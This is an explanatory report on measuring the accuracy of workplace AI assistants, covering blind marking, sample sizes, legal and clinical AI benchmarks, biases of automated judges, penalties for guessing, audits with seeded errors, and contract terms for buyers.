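Marking should be blind, so someone has to remove product names and distinctive links, put every answer in the same format and shuffle the order. Each marker should mark all the products' answers to a given question, so that a harsh marker affects every product equally. A second specialist should mark perhaps a quarter of the answers without seeing the first set of marks. If the two markers often disagree, the marking guide is too vague, and a gap between products may only reflect who marked which answers.

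The report on the test should count errors by severity. Suppose product A makes 20 mild errors, while product B makes five mild errors and one severe one. If the organisation considers a severe error as bad as 24 mild ones, B's errors are as bad as 29 mild ones, so B is worse than A even though it makes fewer errors.

The marking is manageable. With three products, 200 questions and five minutes per answer, it takes 50 hours, and double-marking a quarter of the answers adds 12.5. Writing the scoring guide may well take longer.

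### How many questions are enough

A different set of 200 questions would give a somewhat different score. If a product gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 - p) / n). For a product that scores 80% on 200 questions, the margin is about 5.5 points either way, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%.

| Questions | Margin of error at 80% accuracy | Highest plausible rate of severe errors if the test finds none |
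|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 3% |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 1.5% |
| 800 | ±2.8 points | 0.4% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The last column is calculated with a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of questions. A product that makes no severe errors in 200 questions could still make one in about every 70, which might be several a day in a large office.

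When two products answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose A alone is right on 24 of the 200 questions and B alone is right on 12. A is six percentage points ahead, but two equally good products would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen. A small test can therefore rule out a bad product more easily than it can rank two good ones.

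### A test of legal research tools

In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* reported how four AI products answered 200 questions about American law. Three were legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and the fourth was ChatGPT. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and the vendors never saw them. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI.

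At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing where it came from, and a third reviewer checked any score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, "authoritativeness" (citing valid and relevant sources) for 40%, and giving a clear answer that a lawyer could send to a client for 10%.

The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vals AI dropped one question because the question named the wrong jurisdiction, which left 199 questions. The four-point spread between the products is smaller than the margin of error on one product's score when answers are marked right or wrong. Partial marks and shared questions would narrow that margin, but four points is still too little to say with much confidence which product is best.

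The legal tools' overall lead also depends on how the scores are weighted. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the three legal tools. The legal tools averaged six points higher on authoritativeness, which adds about 2.4 points to their overall score. A firm that checks every citation anyway might reasonably give authoritativeness less weight, which would shrink that lead.

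Markers gave each answer from 0 to 3 points, so two products with the same accuracy score can give different numbers of wrong answers. A product would score 80% if 80% of its answers got full marks and the rest got zero, which would mean 40 wrong answers in 200. Another product would also score 80%, with no wrong answers, if 40% of its answers got full marks and the other 60% got two points for reaching the right conclusion with minor mistakes. A buyer should therefore ask how many answers scored zero.

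The lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products, although some of the AI zeros were technical failures where the product returned nothing. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote shorter answers that left out details in the reference answer. The lawyers did much better where a question relied on professional context. One question was about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers understood that the subject was securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some took the question to be about real estate.

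The winning and losing margins that Vals AI reports don't match the published scores. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 points and lost on others by an average of nine, which would put the products about 21 points ahead overall. The published scores put them five to nine points ahead, so the 31-point figure is best ignored.

The report's biggest gap for a buyer is that it omits LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two services that dominate American legal research. Vals AI invited the most widely used vendors, but some that had signed up for legal research in its previous study declined to join this one. It also lets vendors withdraw before publication. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make the market look better than it is, though a missing product hasn't necessarily done badly. At least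 one of the four vendors is also a Vals AI customer. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so the scores for all four products are out of date.

### Two studies of OpenEvidence

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinical AI tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. It used 500 exam-style questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring guides. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored 97.0% and OpenEvidence 74.3%. But OpenAI developed HealthBench, GPT-5 and the model that marked the answers, GPT-4.1.

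*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026. According to its *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected to this overlap and to the lack of blinded marking by physicians. Both sets of questions were also public, so the general models might have learned the answers in training. In response, the researchers added 100 questions that clinicians had put to a GPT model at NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them. The three general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

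Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 physicians, also blinded, compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For each system, they calculated a "win difference", the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence's win difference was 25 points for accuracy, 39 for the quality of its sources, and between those figures for the other three qualities.

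Win differences are easy to misread because they don't show why a system won. A system that wins 45% of its comparisons, ties 35% and loses 20% has a win difference of 25 points. Its answers could be correct far more often than its rivals', or correct just as often but slightly more precise.

| | *Nature Medicine* paper | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from a hospital's in-house GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
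| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Marking | Each answer from 1 to 4 | Pairs of answers compared |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand, in a browser | Through its API, a direct connection for software |
| Result | General models ahead | OpenEvidence ahead |

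Newer general models can't explain the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies and had the highest score in the first, but did worse than OpenEvidence in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between studies, but this is hard to check because the product has no version numbers.

The source of the questions is a more likely reason. Each study took its questions from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product won. Doctors may ask a general chatbot different questions than they ask a medical reference tool, and each company has presumably tuned its product for the questions it gets. One physician quoted in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. A hospital should therefore take its questions from its own doctors' work, whichever tool they used.

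The method of marking probably mattered too. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence led by 14 points on accuracy. It had come last on questions from the same set when an AI marked the answers using a scoring guide. The versions differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a buyer who read only one of these results would get a very different impression of the product depending on which one it was.

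Both studies also have conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence emailed Feng and colleagues' survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who took part. Only 1.2% completed it, and about half had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin. The 2025 version of the *Nature Medicine* paper discloses that its senior author, Eric Oermann, consulted for Google, which makes Gemini. OpenEvidence has demanded that the paper be retracted. It says the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann stands by the study and told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

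### Is a blinded expert's preference ground truth?

The researchers in both studies asked physicians directly about accuracy. The physicians knew the subject and didn't know which brand they were rating, so their opinions are much better evidence of accuracy than a user's thumbs-up. But their opinions are still impressions of an answer, so they can't be the basis for ground truth.

In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to rate two answers on five qualities. That is enough time to read the answers and notice a familiar mistake, but hardly enough to look anything up, so the physicians could have missed less familiar errors.

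When its answer was the longer of the two, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost. GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. As with the votes on AI search answers, we can't tell from the ratings whether the longer answers were more accurate or only looked more thorough.

The physicians also often disagreed with one another. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Theirs was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Averaging over many physicians reduces this noise but would not remove a shared preference for longer answers.

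The *Nature Medicine* scores have a similar weakness. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If its overall score of 3.24 is an unweighted average of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so its writing accounts for part of its poor result. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that this kind of scoring would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

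A blinded expert's preference is best treated as a better-informed satisfaction rating. It is the right measure of clarity and usefulness. It can also show which product specialists trust more to be accurate, but a hospital can't use it to find out how often either product recommends the wrong drug. To measure that, experts have to decide on the right answer before they see any product's answer.

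### What doctors chose and what performed well

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) took that approach, and a revised version published in July 2026 includes newer products. Its test, NOHARM, uses 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians separately rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 (severe harm if a doctor does it) to 9 (severe harm if a doctor leaves it out). Software then checked which of the actions each AI had recommended.

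The physicians rated actions rather than finished answers, so a product's style couldn't sway them. Their ratings are still opinions, mostly from specialists at academic hospitals, but when an action was clearly appropriate or inappropriate, its three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Such ratings are much closer to ground truth than a preference between two answers.

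The AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. As a group, the four clinical tools in the main comparison did better than the four best general models, a difference in the same direction as Feng and colleagues' result.

Wu and colleagues count moderate errors eight times as heavily as mild ones, and severe errors 24 times as heavily. They chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking, not because they had measured the harm. A buyer who copies the method should set weights that reflect the harm each level of error would do in its own workplace.

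NOHARM's 1,100 items consist of 100 cases, each with an original and ten reworded versions. A product that fails one version of a case will usually fail the others, so given the overlap the researchers report, the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated ones. The reworded versions are still useful because they showed that every model did worse when irrelevant details changed, which a test with one version of each question would have missed.

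AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims first place for the company's own assistant, with a score of 86.15% and the 2.9% severe-error rate. Mullie (2026), the head of medical AI at Doximity, claims first place for Doximity in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI*. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools, so a buyer should treat them as roughly tied.

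The companies also argued about whether to allow re-tests. In a smaller round of tests by hand, one vendor asked for a repeat because it had been updating its system, and the researchers show both results. OpenEvidence's chief executive told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, that a rigorous study wouldn't allow re-tests for "AIs with perfect memories". An organisation can avoid this argument by setting a re-test policy in advance and keeping some unused questions for any repeat. Wu and colleagues keep 70% of their cases private. When they deliberately trained two models on the public cases, both did almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones, so comparing the two scores would make it easy to spot a vendor that had done the same.

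The study also included a trial in which 101 physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases. They could not use AI for two cases, had GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians used its product for 22.3% of the 202 plans where they had a free choice (about 45 plans), compared with 19.8% (about 40) for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other outside chatbots combined.

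OpenEvidence calls what physicians choose "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool". The study gives good reason to doubt that. Most severe errors were omissions, which are especially hard for users to notice. OpenEvidence is also free, which affects how many doctors use it but not whether its answers are right. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the resources physicians chose were associated with better plans, although they ran this analysis afterwards on small numbers.

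The physicians' choices were reasonable, since they wrote better plans when they could use AI and clinical tools performed well as a group. But usage doesn't show which clinical tool is best, and here even a test with thousands of expert ratings couldn't show that.

Some physicians with access to GPT-5.4 never consulted it, and the others often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Physicians with AI scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. A buyer should therefore also watch a few staff work with the product, as the Department for Business and Trade did with its 11 volunteers.

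### How automated judges differ from experts

Marking by specialists is expensive, so many testers have a language model do it. Feng and colleagues had three models repeat the physicians' comparisons on the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the others. With four systems, there are six pairs to put in order, and the published correlations can be converted into the share of pairs that each judge ordered the same way as the physicians:

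| Judge | Pairs in the same order as the physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% |
| A panel of models | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

These averages cover only six pairs on each of five qualities, and the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so the exact percentages mean little. GPT-5.5's high ratings of its own answers, especially for accuracy, are more worrying because the physicians had ranked those answers last. Combining the models into a panel didn't fix the problem.

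Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues studied this self-preference with newer models in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Eight models answered the same 620 questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared its ranking with the other seven models' rankings of that answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

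Hiding the names didn't prevent this bias, and revealing them slightly reduced it. The models may be responding to a familiar style of writing. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which AI judges still gave high scores to long answers that the researchers had paired with unrelated questions.

Automated marking worked much better in NOHARM. On 1,410 decisions about whether an answer included a particular action, the software agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as closely as physicians agreed with each other (0.78). The software had a much easier task, because specialists had already decided which actions were right and it only had to find them in the text. It often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it.

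A buyer can therefore save money by having a model compare answers with the specialists' guide, but shouldn't ask it which answer is better. Even with a guide, the model may still rate its own answers too highly. Pombal and colleagues found this with yes-or-no criteria, in a study that Ansari and colleagues cite. The marking model should come from a company whose products aren't in the test, and a specialist should re-mark a sample of the answers.

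### Penalising wrong guesses

An ordinary accuracy score gives zero for both wrong answers and refusals, so an assistant loses nothing by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, deducts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for a refusal. Net scores range from -100 to 100.

This rule reverses the ranking of the two assistants that knew the same 70 answers out of 100. The one that guessed at the other 30 got 80 right and 20 wrong, so it scores 60, while the one that declined to answer them scores 70. Under this rule, answering raises an assistant's score on average whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does an organisation four times as much harm as a right one does good, the organisation should deduct four points for each wrong answer, which raises that threshold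 to 80%.

In a ranking from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis placed Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra narrowly led on the net score, by 44 to 43. Fable 5.1's two figures imply that it got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined only 9%. GPT-6 Astra had lower accuracy but a higher net score, so it must have given fewer wrong answers.

On the late 2026 ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, at 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't get the question right. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by declining almost every question. On the earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Buyers need to see both accuracy and the hallucination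 rate, preferably measured on their own questions, since an assistant that searches company documents may guess more or less often than the model does alone.

### Testing whole projects

Most of these tests use single questions, but organisations increasingly give AI whole pieces of work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

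These scores are lower than the same models' results on factual questions, partly because a mistake in any one part can fail the whole project. If an agent gets each of ten parts right 92% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated, it will get all ten right on only 43% of projects.

An organisation can run a small version of this test with work it has already finished. It gives the assistant the original brief for a report, then asks specialists to compare the assistant's report with the one staff wrote, without telling them which is which. The specialists are again giving a preference, but they can check the figures and conclusions against a report in which people have had time to find errors.

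## Measuring errors in daily use

An assistant can pass a test on known answers and still do badly at work, because staff choose what to ask it and which of its answers to use. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses AI Consult, a GPT-4o-based tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert when it detects a serious problem. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experienced family doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. They judged 92% safe and appropriate, but Penda's clinicians fully followed the advice only 19.5% of the time.

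Testing AI Consult on its own would have measured its advice but not how clinicians used it. To measure errors in daily use, an organisation can assign the tool at random, audit a sample of outputs, plant errors to see whether staff catch them, or ask users for ratings again once they know the outcome.

### Assigning the tool at random

The organisation randomly chooses which tasks or staff get the assistant, and everyone finishes the work as they normally would, including any checking. Someone then removes the signs of who used AI, and graders mark all the finished work to the same standard. They need to include the work done without AI because people also make mistakes without it. Lijo recommends reporting the difference between the two error rates alongside the time saved.

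Randomising individual tasks, as METR did with its 16 developers, provides more information from a small team. But clinicians at Penda might have applied what they learned from AI Consult to visits without it, so Agweyu and colleagues randomised the 103 clinicians instead. Patients of the same clinician tend to get similar care, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The researchers planned on 9,000 patients providing about as much information as 6,000 unrelated ones.

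The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts who read the notes from 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when the clinician had AI. Researchers also phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial couldn't establish whether patients did any better with AI.

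One weakness of blind grading is that graders see what someone wrote down, and an assistant can improve the write-up without improving the decision. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, examined this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from an AI and could then revise the plan. A doctor separately examined and treated each patient, and later graded the plans from before and after the feedback without being told which was which.

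The doctors who had met the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, which could be chance. In a subset of 59 patients, academic doctors who had only the written notes found a drop of 16 points, while the doctors who had met those same patients found a drop of 4 points, which could also be chance. The doctors on site knew about symptoms that the health workers had missed. But they weren't necessarily right, because much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, where the academic doctors may have had better reasons to value the extra treatment. In an office, graders should at least have the source documents as well as the finished report.

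Using a language model as the grader could exaggerate the benefit further. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study at Penda that OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Doctors who graded a random sample of visits found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1's grades of visits from the same study showed 22% fewer.

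The number of reports needed depends on how small a difference the organisation wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in faulty reports from 20% to 10%, it needs about 200 reports in each group. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900 in each. Both figures rise if each employee contributes several reports. Almost no organisation can collect enough data to detect a change in the rate of rare disasters. Simulations for the Penda trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

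### Auditing a random sample of outputs

An audit takes less work because it needs no comparison group. The organisation logs every output, and a specialist checks a random sample against the sources, including outputs that nobody rated or disputed. If the specialist checks both the assistant's draft and the version staff used, comparing the two shows how many errors staff corrected.

The audit can start before anyone relies on the tool. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access to it, so the system logged its alerts without displaying them.

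The Government Digital Service relied on users' opinions to judge the quality of work done with Copilot, but it checks its own public chatbot more directly. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), subject experts and automated tools assess the chatbot's answers, and accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, so one that covers half the question fails. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* adds that staff reviewed over 1,000 questions and answers by hand, alongside surveys and diaries.

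It takes less effort to have users check the assistant's output in their own work. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the notes. They graded 356 of the 7,545 drafts, and filling in the grading form took a median of 38 seconds. They found omissions in 18% of the graded drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

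But the doctors were grading drafts about their own visits, usually from memory a few hours later. A doctor who had forgotten a detail would not have noticed that the draft left it out. The hospital also asked each doctor for 20 gradings, or 620 in total, and received little more than half. The ungraded drafts could have been better or worse than the graded ones.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on self-audits, citing the difficulty of independent validation when vendors keep their models secret. This secrecy makes a scribe's errors hard to predict, but an auditor could still count them by comparing notes with recordings of the visits, if patients consent.

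An audit's result can depend more on who does it than on how many cases they check. Penda's own quality team scored 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and colleagues report that a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. If that were the true rate in both reviews, a sample of 100 would contain none only about one time in 3,000, so the two groups probably had different standards of harm or looked at different kinds of cases. An organisation should write down what counts as an error before the audit and have outsiders mark part of the sample.

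Long documents make audits slow. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of sworn testimony, where one transcript often exceeds several hundred pages. The prototype uses a language model to list the facts in a transcript, with page and line numbers, and to mark those that the summary omits or gets wrong. In one example, a summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited lines support only the amount. The researchers have not yet measured how much time the prototype saves or how many errors it misses. The model could omit the same fact from both the list and the summary, so an auditor should still read a few transcripts in full.

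Audits can also help an organisation decide when staff may stop checking. Lijo gives an example in which checking a draft takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes ten, and missing one loses ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold, the organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

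### Planting errors to see how many people catch

An audit of drafts measures how often the assistant is wrong, but not how often its users notice. An evaluator can measure this detection rate directly by inserting known mistakes, called seeded errors, into realistic outputs, giving the outputs to staff in the usual format and counting how many of the mistakes staff correct.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

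An organisation can estimate the total number of errors by dividing the number staff report by the detection rate. Suppose staff catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, or 40%, and report four genuine errors in every 100 answers. The assistant is then making about 4 / 0.4 = 10 errors per 100 answers. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 seeded errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%, which puts the total between about 7 and 15.

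It also assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A misspelt name is easy to invent but also easy to catch. Omissions are harder to catch, even for AI. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems tested caught 93 between them, and all seven they missed were deletions. The best source of seeded errors is probably the organisation's own audit, since an error that one employee missed can be used to test others.

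Seeding too many errors can change how people check. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. By comparison, *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports 117 errors in 800 consecutive real reports (14.6%), and notes that its own test with 127 planted errors had a higher density of errors. Lijo varied the error rate that an AI checker was told to expect. When the prompt gave a rate ten times too low, the checker verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the rate was correct. If people react similarly, staff who often encounter planted errors will check more carefully than usual, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

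In medicine and law, testing users with planted errors can do harm, because an error that nobody catches could change a patient's dose or end up in a court filing. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing AI tools for patient messages in an isolated environment, away from the live record system. Lawyers could run similar tests on closed cases. These tests are somewhat less realistic, because people may check answers differently when they know that no patient or client is involved.

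For lower-risk work, an organisation could plant errors in live drafts if one person keeps a list of them and removes any that remain before the document leaves the team. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to rank individuals, or people will hunt for planted errors at the expense of their other work.

The direct costs are small, since 50 seeded errors might take a specialist two days to write and insert.

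### Asking again when the outcome is known

The organisation can also repeat its satisfaction survey once the outcome is known. Staff rate an answer on the day they receive it, and the system stores the rating with the answer. When the helpdesk ticket closes or the forecast period ends, the system shows staff the answer and the outcome and asks the same question again. It should also ask about answers that nobody rated the first time.

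The Nigerian study comes close to this design. After each patient, health workers said whether the AI's feedback had helped them provide better care. They said it had in 95% of visits and reported an AI error in only 0.5%. The doctors on site, who usually graded the plans that evening or the next day, after laboratory results had arrived, saw little or no improvement. The results also showed that the AI had led health workers to drop some malaria tests that came back negative, but to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that also came back negative.

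The later judgments came from doctors rather than the health workers, so part of the gap reflects who did the rating rather than when they did it. The health workers also knew about more errors than they reported. In a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the AI's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that the health workers rarely reported errors because each report required a written explanation. An organisation that wants staff to report errors should let them do so with one click.

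Delayed ratings cost little once the system is in place, but they work only where the outcome is known soon and depends mainly on the answer. Medical outcomes are often known soon enough, but most patients at a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician writes. In the earlier study, Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda got answers for only about 39% of visits.

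### Combining ratings with an audit

An organisation with thousands of ratings and a small audit may want to use both. Suppose staff rated 10,000 answers last quarter and called 92% of them good. A specialist audits 400 of them, drawn at random:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 307 | 61 | 368 |
| Rated bad | 17 | 15 | 32 |
| Total | 324 | 76 | 400 |

Users rated 92% of the audited answers good, the same as in the full set, but only 81% were correct. The assistant's estimated accuracy is therefore 81%, give or take 3.8 points. The other 9,600 ratings don't justify a higher estimate, because users rated 61 of the 76 wrong answers in the audit good.

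The ratings do contain some information, since 83% of the well-rated answers were correct, compared with 53% of the badly rated ones. Suppose that, by chance, 94% of the audited answers had good ratings instead of 92%. The sample would then be slightly too favourable, and the auditor could correct for it:

adjusted accuracy = audited accuracy - b × (share rated good in the audit - share rated good overall)

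Here b is the gap in accuracy between well-rated and badly rated answers, about 0.3. The correction is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, which lowers an audited accuracy of 81% to 80.4%. Statisticians call a measure used this way a control variate.

The correction makes the estimate more precise, but only by removing the chance variation that ratings can account for. That variation's share of the total variance equals the squared correlation between ratings and correctness. In the table the correlation is about 0.2, so the ratings reduce the variance by at most 4%, however many the organisation collects.

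| Correlation with correctness | Largest cut in variance | Margin of error with 400 audits | Audits needed for the same margin without ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | ±3.8 points | 417 |
| 0.5 | 25% | ±3.3 points | 533 |
| 0.8 | 64% | ±2.3 points | 1,111 |

At a correlation of 0.2, all 10,000 ratings are worth about as much as auditing 17 more answers.

AI researchers use the same idea and call it prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. In AI evaluation, the predictions often come from a language model that marks every answer. If its marks correlated at 0.8 with the specialist's, they would be well worth using.

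A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the predictions get, much like choosing b in the formula. This matters when the predictions are poor. If the auditor in the example gave the ratings full weight by setting b to 1, the margin of error would grow from 3.8 points to about 4.2, and ignoring the ratings would be better.

Ratings are more useful for finding errors to fix. Nearly half of the badly rated answers in the table were wrong, compared with a sixth of the others, so a team that wants to improve the assistant should start with the badly rated ones. But if auditors check 200 answers of each kind and average the results equally, they will estimate overall accuracy at 68%. To get the correct estimate of 81%, they have to weight each group by its share of all answers.

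### A buying procedure

A buyer should set the accuracy threshold before seeing any product, with separate limits for severe errors and for each important kind of task. The buyer can then rule out products that are clearly too inaccurate by testing them on questions with known answers, pilot the rest, and audit a random sample of each product's outputs.

If the buyer requires a score of 80%, an audited score of 81%, give or take 3.8 points, doesn't show whether the product meets that threshold. It would take about 5,900 audited answers to show that a product at 81% is above 80%. The buyer should decide in advance whether a product this close to the threshold passes. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, it seems reasonable to require the lower end of the range to be above the threshold.

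Staff satisfaction is a good way to choose among products that pass the accuracy threshold, because it measures how usable they are. For example, GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to respond in its pilots, and people were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers. A high satisfaction rating shouldn't make up for failing the accuracy threshold.

To make later audits possible, the contract should give the organisation a complete log it can export, including each request, the answer, the model version, any sources the assistant retrieved and the user's edits. In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor calculated how much doctors had changed each draft, but because of technical problems the hospital got this figure for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Doctors had left 15% of those 960 unedited, and the hospital couldn't check whether the same was true of the rest.

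The organisation also needs the right to have outside specialists audit the outputs, and notice of any model change so it can repeat the audit. The contract should state what happens if accuracy falls below the threshold, such as a deadline for repairs followed by a right to end it. The vendor shouldn't see the audit questions in advance or train on them.

Finally, the contract should let the customer publish its methods and results, even if they are unflattering. The vendor can have a few weeks to point out factual mistakes, but should not be able to block publication. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release AI Consult's inputs and outputs, with patients' identities removed, along with the experts' scores for 2,000 visits. If workplace customers did the same, later buyers could consult measured error rates instead of relying on testimonials.
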